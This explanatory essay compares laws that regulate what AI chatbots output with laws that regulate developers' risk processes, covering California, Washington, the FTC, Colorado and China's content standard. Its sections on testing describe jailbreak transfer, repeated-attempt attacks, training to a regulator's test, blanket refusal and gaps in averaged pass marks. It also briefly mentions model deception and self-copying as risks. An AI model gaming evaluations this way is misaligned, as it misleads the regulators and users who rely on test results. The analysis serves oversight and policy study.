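# Laws on what AI models may say or do, compared with laws on how developers manage risk

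## What it means to regulate a model's output or a developer's process

Governments have mostly regulated generative AI, software that writes text or makes images at a user's request, in two ways. Some laws govern what the software produces. For example, they require a chatbot to tell people that it is a machine, or forbid it to show sexual material to children. Other laws govern how the company that develops the software manages risk. They require the company to look for dangers, publish a plan for dealing with them, and tell the government when something goes wrong.

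California enacted one law regulating output and one regulating process within two weeks in the autumn of 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person talking to one would take it for a human, the company that offers it must give a clear notice that it is not. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, reproduced in the legislation database AGORA, applies to the largest companies that train the most capable models. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

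A company breaches SB 243 if its companion chatbot misleads users into thinking it is human and carries no notice, however much care the company took. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a plan, and a very bad answer from a model does not by itself breach that duty. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, points out that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

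The notice is an example of an *output mandate*, a legal duty that depends on a model's outputs, including its refusals, however the developer produced them. The risk plan is an example of a *process mandate*, a legal duty that depends on what the developer does (assess, document, publish, report, submit to an audit), regardless of the outputs. The *developer* is the company that trains a model. The *operator* is the company that offers a model to users as a service, and is often the developer. Process mandates can also apply to operators.

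### Three kinds of output mandate

The simplest output mandate requires a company to tell users something. SB 243 requires the notice described above and, for users the operator knows are minors, a repeat of it at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break. The company can write this short text once and show it in a banner above the chat window, which would satisfy the law without changing the model.

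A duty not to produce something reaches further, because it covers answers that nobody has written in advance, and its scope depends on a few words. *The Rest of the West*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-policy think tank, compares California's law with those that Oregon and Washington passed in 2026. For conversations with minors, California's ban covers both sexually explicit images and statements that directly tell the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Oregon's extends to statements that merely suggest it, and Washington's to "suggestive dialogue". Software can detect explicit images fairly mechanically, but whether a line of dialogue is suggestive depends on what came before it. The Forum expects operators to respond to that vagueness by moderating more conservatively than the law requires. Regulators can also measure how often a model avoids forbidden content, as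 a Chinese standard does by calculating the share of sampled outputs free of 31 listed risks.

The remaining kind of duty concerns overall slant or accuracy. It applies to a pattern across many answers, so no single answer need be unlawful. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). When inviting comments, the FTC (2026) said that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), wrong answers that come from real technical limits are not violations in themselves, and neither is blocking illegal content.

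A duty of this kind needs a baseline, some idea of what the model would have answered if nobody had distorted it. Critics of the proposal challenged this baseline. The State Attorneys General (2026) replied that models are not inherently unbiased, and the law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), argued that the FTC had misunderstood how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, objected that the FTC would become the judge of which outputs are accurate enough. The objection is hard to answer on contested moral and political subjects, since a model's answers about abortion, for example, depend on what somebody chose to train it on. It has less force where a question has a settled answer. If a company trained its model to misstate the safety record of the company's own products, anyone would agree that it had distorted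 the output.

### Where a company can act on output

The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, a late version of that state's chatbot bill, targets, for example, companion chatbots that claim to be human, including when a user asks. A company can act at six points to stop such claims.

A developer who wants to change what a model says can start with the training data. A language model learns by predicting the next words in an enormous body of text. People wrote most of that text and described themselves as people, so a model with only this training may well claim to have had a childhood. The developer can remove or add documents before training starts, but this is slow and imprecise. Repeating the main training run of a large model is expensive, and nobody can predict well how a given document will affect a given answer.

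Fine-tuning is further training after the main training run, on far fewer examples. For example, a developer might collect conversations in which users ask whether they are talking to a person, mark "no" as the right reply, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output for a given input) until it reliably gives that reply. Developers use the same method to teach a model what to refuse. The model uses the new weights wherever it is deployed, so a change prompted by one state's law can reach users in every other state.

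System instructions, such as "never claim to be human", are text that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The operator can change them in minutes without changing the model's weights, and one model can run under different instructions for different customers. But a persistent user can sometimes get the model to ignore them.

An external filter is separate software, such as a word list or a second, smaller model, that checks the user's message or the model's answer and blocks disallowed text. The model may still write that it is human, but the user never sees the sentence. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that California's and Washington's bans on self-harm content may call for stronger filtering and monitoring.

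The last two options are commercial decisions. A company can refuse service to users in the state or country where the law applies. Or it can withdraw a feature, such as the romantic characters that made the false claim likely, and keep the rest of the product running.

An output mandate usually lets the company choose among these methods. A law about what models say may therefore have no effect on how anyone trains them, because a filter or a regional block is often a cheaper way to comply. Companies also combine methods, and an outsider who sees only a refusal often cannot tell which of them produced it.

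Not every company has all six options. An operator that rents a model over the internet controls the instructions, its own filters, the regions it serves and the features it offers. It cannot change the training data, and it can fine-tune the model only as far as the developer allows.

### Who carries the duty

It therefore matters whom a law binds, and many laws called AI content laws do not bind the model's developer.

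Some laws on AI-generated material bind the person who posts it. Laws against deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings of real people, often do this. Others bind the platform that hosts the post, which may have to label it or take it down. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 binds both. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them. Neither duty falls on a developer merely because its model made the image.

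SB 243 applies to operators, defined as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A start-up that runs a companion app on a rented model is an operator. The laboratory that trained the model has no duties under SB 243 for that app, though the start-up may ask it for help in complying. The laboratory may have duties if it offers its own chatbot to the public. California and Washington both define companion chatbots by what a system can do, so general-purpose chatbots may fall within these laws even if nobody markets them as companions, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

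SB 53 places its duties on developers that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model (one of the most capable general models, which the law defines by the computing power used to train them). According to the Justice Department's (2026) summary, Colorado's 2024 AI Act instead placed duties on both "developers" and "deployers" of systems for purposes such as mortgage lending and choosing job candidates.

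### Where the two kinds mix

Many provisions try to control content by requiring protocols and reports. SB 243's notice requirement is an output mandate, but its rule on suicide regulates the operator's process. A chatbot may not engage with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report covers the operator's protocols and the number of times it referred users to crisis services, but not how often the chatbot produced the content the protocol is meant to prevent.

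One harmful answer probably does not break the law by itself, because the provision requires an operator to maintain a protocol, and a protocol can exist and still fail. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the provision more broadly, as direct regulation of what the system outputs. If harmful answers kept coming, a claimant could fairly argue that the operator was not really maintaining the protocol, and a court might agree.

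Washington's chatbot bill moved from regulating output towards regulating the operator's process as legislators amended it. Under the earlier text, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, an operator "must prohibit and prevent" its chatbots from claiming to be human, so a single such claim would have been a breach. Under the later *ESHB 2225*, the operator must "implement reasonable measures" to prohibit and prevent the same claims. One claim is then not enough to establish a breach, which also depends on what the operator did beforehand to prevent it.

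A law that regulates process can also push a developer to change its model's output. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, lists risk policies, annual impact assessments and disclosures among the process duties in Colorado's act. But the act also required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, which shows up in a system's results. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the act compelled it to alter what Grok says. Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register (2025) published four months earlier, had already warned that Colorado's ban might force models to produce false results. That warning assumes that the unadjusted result was true, the same doubtful baseline as in the FTC's proposal. Even so, a company that finds a disparity and has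 a duty to prevent it will normally have to change its system's output. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, and the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

A developer can also create a duty for itself about its model's output. Under SB 53, a developer commits a breach if it fails to follow its own published plan. If the developer promises in that plan that the model will refuse a certain kind of request, the model's answers become evidence of whether the developer followed the plan.

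### A test for classifying a provision

Because titles and summaries mislead, it helps to put three questions to each provision separately.

1. What fact proves a breach?
2. Who must hold the evidence of that fact?
3. Would a different output cure the breach, if the company's conduct stayed the same?

A pure output mandate is breached when a model produces something prohibited or leaves out something required. Anyone who used the system can have the evidence, and a different output would have avoided the breach. A developer breaches a pure process mandate by lacking a required document, making a false statement or skipping a required step. The evidence is mostly inside the company, and no output from the model would fix the breach.

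| Provision | Fact that proves a breach | Who holds the evidence | Would a different output cure it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, notice that the chatbot is not human | A chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person, with no notice | The user | Yes | Output mandate |
| Washington, earlier text, no claims to be human | One such claim | The user | Yes | Output mandate |
| Washington, later text, "reasonable measures" against such claims | Absent or inadequate measures | Mostly the operator | No, though without a false claim few would complain | Mixed |
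| SB 243, self-harm protocol | No working protocol, or no published details | The operator, apart from what it publishes | No, on the narrower reading | Process mandate with a content goal |
| SB 53, risk plan | No published plan, or a departure from it | Mostly the developer | No, unless the plan promises a particular output | Process mandate |
| FTC proposal on accuracy | Undisclosed steering of outputs | The company, plus anyone who samples enough answers | Yes, but disclosure might cure it too | Output mandate about slant |

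The FTC's proposal is hard to classify. It concerns output, but a sample of slanted answers would not show that the company had steered the model. Evidence of that is probably in training records and system instructions. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the target as distortion towards undisclosed objectives, away from those that users request or reasonably expect. A company could therefore avoid the charge by telling its users about the slant, without changing the model.

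Even when a law clearly regulates a model's output, a breach can be hard to prove. Washington's law restricts "excessive praise" of minors where it serves to prolong their use of a chatbot, but doesn't define the phrase. A parent could have the entire transcript and still not know whether it shows a breach. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, argued more generally that claimants can meet a burden of proof only if requirements are clear, testable and tied to concrete features of the product.

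What either kind of law achieves also depends on enforceability, verification and the effect on training. Enforceability is whether somebody has the legal power and a reason to act on a breach, and whether the rule would survive a challenge in court. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while under SB 53 only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Verification is whether a person outside the company can find out if it is complying. The effect on training is whether the law changes the model itself or only the notices, filters and documents around it.

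## What each kind of rule lets a regulator check

A regulator can verify compliance only with rules about things it can observe. Scholars studied this problem in the regulation of food, chemicals and car exhausts long before generative AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. *Technology-based regulation* prescribes the means, such as a particular pollution filter. *Performance-based regulation* sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets the company choose the means. *Management-based regulation* requires the company to study the hazards in its own operations and plan how to control them, and often to carry out the plan.

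Most output mandates are close to performance-based regulation and most process mandates are management-based, but the match is imperfect. SB 243's notice requirement looks more like a technology-based rule because it prescribes a feature of the product. The results that matter to Coglianese and Lazer are effects on society, such as how many people fall ill. A chatbot's refusal is only a proxy for such an effect, because a user who gets no answer may find one elsewhere.

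### Which kind of rule fits which problem

According to Coglianese and Lazer, a regulator can set a performance standard if results are easy to measure, and can prescribe the methods companies use if the companies are alike and their technology is stable. If results are hard to measure and companies differ, management-based regulation may be the only practical choice.

Meat safety was a problem of this sort. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after the meat has shipped. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore required meat plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits at each one and keep records. Chemical safety is harder still to check, because accidents are rare and no laboratory test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely.

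A regulator can easily observe whether a chatbot gives notice that it is not human. The risk that a model will help somebody build a biological weapon is more like the risk of a chemical accident, because a regulator can't wait to count the failures. The theory therefore favours an output mandate for the notice and a process mandate for the weapons risk. California roughly followed this division, using an output mandate in SB 243 and a process mandate in SB 53.

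*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for management-based regulation of AI as a whole. A regulator can test an AI braking system the same way as any other brake, because it has one function. A general-purpose model has so many uses that no uniform test covers them, and those uses keep changing. The paper allows exceptions where the risk is well specified. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks for self-harm instructions.

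That exception applies to many output mandates, which cover only one topic or one group of users. Few legislatures try to regulate everything a general model says. The argument is strong against a general duty to be safe or accurate, but much weaker against a ban on showing sexual images to minors.

Another objection is that management-based rules favour large companies. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) predicts that they could lead to monopoly or oligopoly, and cites the few companies that dominate most American industries. That concentration has many other causes, so it is weak evidence. Still, writing the same risk plan is a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google, which is a reason to exempt smaller companies.

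### Planning and carrying out the plan

A law can require a company to plan without requiring it to act on the plan. Coglianese and Lazer model the difference. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's gain or loss from carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. Let P₁ be the expected penalty for having no plan, and P₂ the expected penalty for leaving a plan on the shelf. The company's payoffs are then:

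- −P₁ if it does not plan
- −C − P₂ if it plans but does not act
- M − C if it plans and acts

Once it has a plan, the company will carry it out if M is greater than −P₂, that is, if any loss from acting is smaller than the penalty for not acting. If M is positive, the regulator only has to require a plan. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to make them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

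If M is negative, the regulator must also enforce the plan, which gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would earn the company $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 before its cost. If it also has a 10% chance of revealing a $2 million safety measure that the regulator would force the company to adopt, its expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company does better by not planning. The regulator therefore has to require the planning too, and check that it was thorough.

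SB 53 requires a developer both to write a safety plan and to follow it, but the developer can still lower its risk of a violation by promising little. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. On that view, a developer with a weak plan could comply fully with the law.

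### Regulating companies instead of models

A process mandate for frontier AI must also define which developers it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. Under this *entity-based regulation*, the duties also concern the company's activities as a whole. SB 53 is a hybrid, because its coverage of developers depends partly on a model's training compute (computing power).

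Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is a poor guide to risk. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Compute is also hard to count, because somebody has to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed counting rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work. Nobody checks the totals independently, either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures reported by developers.

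Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the alternative of a law that applies to any model with dangerous properties. They argue that it would reward developers for not investigating their models, much as the $2 million safety measure rewards a company for not planning.

Officials can follow spending more easily than training methods, and large companies already keep accounts. But someone would still have to decide which spending counts as AI research, and a company might split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their proposal is more vulnerable if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models from smaller companies. They concede that they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the leading companies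 would still need rules of their own.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Regulators would test every model above the threshold and restrict only those that proved dangerous, leaving most start-ups alone. *Beyond Training* (2026) also accepts using compute to select models for scrutiny, but not to govern them after training. This position seems right, and it is compatible with entity-based duties, because a threshold can identify which companies to examine without limiting what the regulator examines there.

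The main advantage of risk-management rules for verification is their wider scope. Testing a public chatbot will not reveal that a developer guards its algorithms badly, fails to vet its staff or runs a risky model only inside the company. A regulator with authority over the whole company can ask about all of these. A proposal in Lawfare would give much of that authority to an industry body supervised by a government agency. The body's rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle development, and the proposal relies on how the body is governed to prevent both.

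### What a test of outputs can prove

Suppose a regulator asks a model 300 questions that it should refuse and requires it to refuse at least 95% of them, the figures used in China's standard for generative AI. The model can miss up to 15 questions and still pass. If the questions are a random sample and the answers are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing.

| True refusal rate | Expected misses in 300 questions | Chance of passing |
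|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | About 1 in 800 |
| 93% | 21 | About 10% |
| 95% | 15 | About 57% |
| 97% | 9 | About 98% |

The test reliably catches a model well below the standard, but it is unreliable for models close to it. A model that exactly meets the standard fails more than four times in ten, so a careful developer will aim for about 97%. A less careful developer may retake the test instead. If the regulator allows seven attempts with fresh questions, a model with a true rate of 93% has a better than even chance of passing at least once. With 3,000 questions, a model at 93% would almost never pass, but a model exactly at the standard would still pass only about half the time.

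Detecting rare failures takes far larger samples. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. That value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean answers. After 300 clean answers, the model might still fail once in every hundred questions. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean answers. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million questions a day would still produce about 100 failures.

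Software can send a model three million questions, but a person or a program has to judge the answers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI that sorts policy texts by topic, separates stability (the same result on repeated runs) from correctness (agreement with human coders). Neither is enough to show that a measurement suits its purpose. An automatic grader that counted every apology as a refusal would be perfectly stable, but it would be wrong whenever a model apologized and then gave the forbidden instructions.

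The arithmetic also holds only if the test questions resemble what users ask. Three million clean answers about cooking reveal almost nothing about how a model handles requests for explosives. Users who want forbidden material also choose their questions deliberately, and they can keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, somebody who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then share the wording that worked. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence that jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) can carry over from one model to many others. A model's failure rate in use can therefore rise suddenly without any change to the model.

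Outsiders can run such tests on a public model, but they may need the developer's permission. The *California Report* notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and that in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for independent testing.

### What records can prove

Records can show that a company took a step, but not that the step worked. An inspector can use them to check whether a developer tested a model before release, what the test found and who approved the release. Records can also reveal things that sampling the model's outputs from outside would not, such as a failure that the company knew about and did not fix.

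The early years of the American food rules show how hard it is to inspect a planning process. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year and examined a single product line. That line wasn't running about half the time, so inspectors could review only the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plants had not analysed their hazards fully.

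The meat still seems to have become safer. Salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. Those figures don't control for other causes, so the rules may have caused only part of the drop, but they suggest that a management-based rule can help even when compliance is poor. The USDA learned of the improvement by sampling meat, and its inspectors' records could not have shown it. Likewise, a regulator that wants to know whether a developer's safety plan works will need to test models as well as read files.

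Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the FDA, which has fewer resources for the number of plants it covers, does not. Frontier AI has fewer companies to supervise than the food industry, and a regulator with only ten developers could read every plan closely. Finding people able to judge the plans would be harder. Coglianese and Lazer warn that where results are hard to measure, good management also tends to be hard to recognise.

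Independent auditors could supply some of that expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. Auditors whom the company chooses and pays also have a reason to be lenient.

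### How companies can comply without reducing harm

Companies can satisfy an output test by preparing for the test. The best-known case is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel engines to run cleanly under laboratory conditions. Coglianese and Nash recount in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the engines emitted more than 40 times the permitted level of pollution on the road. Truck-engine makers had done much the same in the 1990s. Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance rules are only as effective as the tests behind them.

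A company can also defeat the purpose of a test without cheating. Cary Coglianese gives two examples in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review. American regulators required medicine bottles that children could not open, but many adults found the bottles so difficult that they left them open. Air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but they put children and smaller adults at greater risk.

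A developer could fine-tune a model to reliably refuse questions like those in the regulator's test, but the model might still answer the same request if it were reworded or made late in a long conversation. The developer could also pass the test by making the model refuse everything on a sensitive topic. A test that counts only refusals would give full marks to a model that refused to explain how vaccines work. The regulator can reduce both problems by keeping its questions secret, changing them often and adding harmless questions that the model must answer.

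Coglianese and Crum warn that companies under process mandates may produce the required analyses and plans only as a formality unless somebody audits them. A company may also leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to find. The main reason for management-based regulation is that companies know their own operations better than regulators do, but they can also use that knowledge to work out what they can safely hide. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) predicts that AI companies will have considerable room to manipulate the information they share, and compares them to banks that game the stress tests meant to show whether they could survive a crisis. The *California Report* discusses a related worry, "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change.

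Outsiders have a better chance of exposing a company that cheats on a test than one that writes a risk plan it doesn't follow. A small non-profit group exposed Volkswagen's deception by paying a university researcher to test two cars on the road, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Anyone with access to a chatbot can run a similar check by rewording the test questions. To show that a risk assessment was a sham, an outsider usually needs the company's internal documents or an employee willing to talk. But cheating can go undetected for years even when outsiders can test the product, as Volkswagen's did for nearly seven.

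### Predictions

If this theory holds for AI, evidence from laws already in force should show several patterns.

1. Companies should comply more often with a duty to show a fixed notice than with a duty to control open-ended conversation, because the notice is cheap to provide and easy to check. Widespread missing notices would mean that visibility achieves little without enforcement.
2. Models that must pass a refusal test should do well on questions like those in the test and worse on reworded ones. They should also refuse some harmless questions on the same subjects. Equally good results on unfamiliar wording would suggest that developers had trained for more than the test.
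3. Developers under process mandates should publish the required documents but make few promises specific enough to break. The record of mandatory audits for hiring software offers an early comparison. Plans with measurable limits, and releases that developers delayed because of them, would count against this prediction.
4. Most proven breaches of process mandates should come to light through leaks, whistleblowers or accidents, and few through routine reading of published plans.
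5. A measured pass mark for outputs should change models more than a duty to plan does, except where an external filter is a cheaper way to pass. A process mandate should affect training mainly when a regulator or auditor can test the model against the developer's own plan.

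## China's rules on what generative AI may say

China's rules on AI output are unusually broad, covering almost anything a public chatbot might say and any images, audio or video it might generate. A 2023 regulation lists what companies must keep out of their services, and a national standard adds numerical pass marks. Companies must also file their services with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can test a model before the public uses it. Newer rules require labels on AI-generated material and restrict chatbots that imitate human companions.

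### The Interim Measures of 2023

The basic regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, reproduced in AGORA. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued it in July 2023, and it took effect that August. It applies to "providers", which include companies that run a chatbot and companies that supply a model to other businesses through a programming interface. A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China is exempt.

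Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article also bans content that other laws prohibit, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".

Article 4's ban on political content is unqualified, so it is a pure output mandate. Other parts of the article require providers to take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that an April 2023 draft had set goals that companies would have had to meet in every case. Washington's legislators similarly softened their chatbot bill by adding the words "reasonable measures".

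Providers also bear legal responsibility as the producers of the content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities. Under Article 19, inspectors can require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its staff labelled the data. The CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which could include blocking them.

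Article 17 contains the main procedural requirement. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing. In practice, the phrase covers ordinary public chatbots and image generators.

The penalties in Article 21 are mild. The article refers violations to other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law. If those statutes don't cover a violation, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The April 2023 draft had included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), a commentary on the final text, notes that the drafters removed both the fines and a power to terminate services.

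Because Article 21 relies on the Cybersecurity Law, changes to that law can alter the penalties for AI providers. China's legislature amended the law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendments added the law's first article on AI, which supports research and calls for closer monitoring of risks. They also raised the maximum fine for companies that fail to stop the spread of banned information to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases, a hundred times the figure in the abandoned draft.

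### A voluntary standard that providers cannot easily ignore

The Interim Measures do not set pass marks or test methods. TC260, a national standards committee, supplied both in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. A draft national standard followed in May 2024, and the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some companies that must pass the tests helped draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

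The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a provider does not break the law merely by departing from it. The standard matters because of filing, which its introduction lists as one of its purposes. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's article on the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the standard as a detailed guide to the documents developers must submit when they file. A provider could try to demonstrate safety another way, but it would risk its launch.

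The earlier TC260-003 told developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. The May 2024 draft of the standard dropped that passage, and the final standard's list of risks does not include those dangers. The draft also dropped a clause telling providers to build only on foundation models (general models that other companies can adapt) that had completed a filing. Some readers had taken that clause as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama.

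### The 31 risks

The standard sorts its risks into five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, gender or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
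| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers from, for example, a medical service |

The standard's list of 31 risks is less precise than it looks. Four of the risks are catch-all categories, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". Others require a lot of judgement. For example, the standard does not define harm to the national image, so reasonable graders could disagree about whether an answer on a famine or a border dispute causes it. Each provider must write its own criteria for recognising each risk.

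The standard gives the most attention to the first two groups, which together contain 17 risks. Its minimum requirements for blocked keywords and for questions a model must refuse cover only these two groups. Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the standard's top priority.

### Controls on training data and keywords

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", meaning it contains a risk from any of the first four groups, the provider must reject the source. It must check again after collection, then filter all the data that remains. In the final assessment, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio or video) and must find at least 96% of them acceptable. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of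 that sample must pass.

The standard also requires developers to treat the safety of a model's output as "one of the primary evaluation indicators" when they judge results during training. It suggests that they train the model against a bank of risky questions and test it again afterwards, or fine-tune it on examples that staff have labelled for safety. A reviewer must approve every safety label. A provider that follows the standard has to train its model for safety as well as filter its answers.

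The provider must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for the filtering and update it at least once a week. The library must contain at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so the provider decides how to distribute the rest. It can use the keywords to clean training data and to screen what users type. It must also announce a rule that users who repeatedly enter banned material face measures such as suspension.

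### The output tests

A provider must prepare one bank of test questions covering all 31 risks, another of questions the model should refuse, and a third of questions it should answer. The provider must update all three at least monthly. An appendix describes how to use them.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified rate, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 risks |
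| Qualified rate, judged by software | 2,000 (same bank) | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 risks |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of permitted questions | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The *qualified rate* applies to "model-generated content", which a note elsewhere in the standard defines as the model's original output before any other processing. On that wording, a provider whose model falls short of 90% cannot reach it by adding an external filter. It has to change the model's training or perhaps its instructions.

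The permitted questions stop a model from passing by refusing everything. The bank of these questions must include at least 20 on each of several sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A specialised model can skip subjects outside its field, but a general chatbot must answer questions about Chinese politics and still refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously invite illegal content.

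The pass marks are averages over all the questions, so a model can pass despite failing every question on one risk. The bank of forbidden questions needs only 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, which is 4% of a bank of 500. A model could answer all 20 questions about separatism, refuse all the others, and still pass with a refusal rate of 96%. The qualified rate is looser and allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. Providers are unlikely to rely on either gap, because the regulator can test the model with its own questions about separatism.

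Bit Wise also faulted the 2024 draft for testing models with simple questions and answers, without requiring anyone to try to trick them over several turns of conversation. The final test methods also rely on question banks, although providers must separately monitor user input for attacks. Bit Wise adds that Chinese chatbots usually end a conversation after a refusal, which makes it harder for a user to keep trying.

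### How the provider tests itself

The provider runs all these tests. It writes the questions and the criteria for judging the answers, and its own staff usually do the judging. It may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders reported in 2024 that almost no providers had done so. These measurements of output therefore depend on the provider's honesty.

Many of the standard's other checks are reviews of paperwork. For example, an assessor checks whether a developer made safety a priority in training by reading its technical plans and training records to confirm that they describe suitable measures and test results. American inspectors judged food-safety plans on the same kind of evidence, and it has the same limits here. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data are hard to enforce. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could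 use forbidden data and hide it. CSET also doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

### Filing and the regulator's own tests

Filing gives the regulator a way to check the provider's results. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. It typically ran as follows:

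1. The company completed an older registration for algorithms, which was largely a formality.
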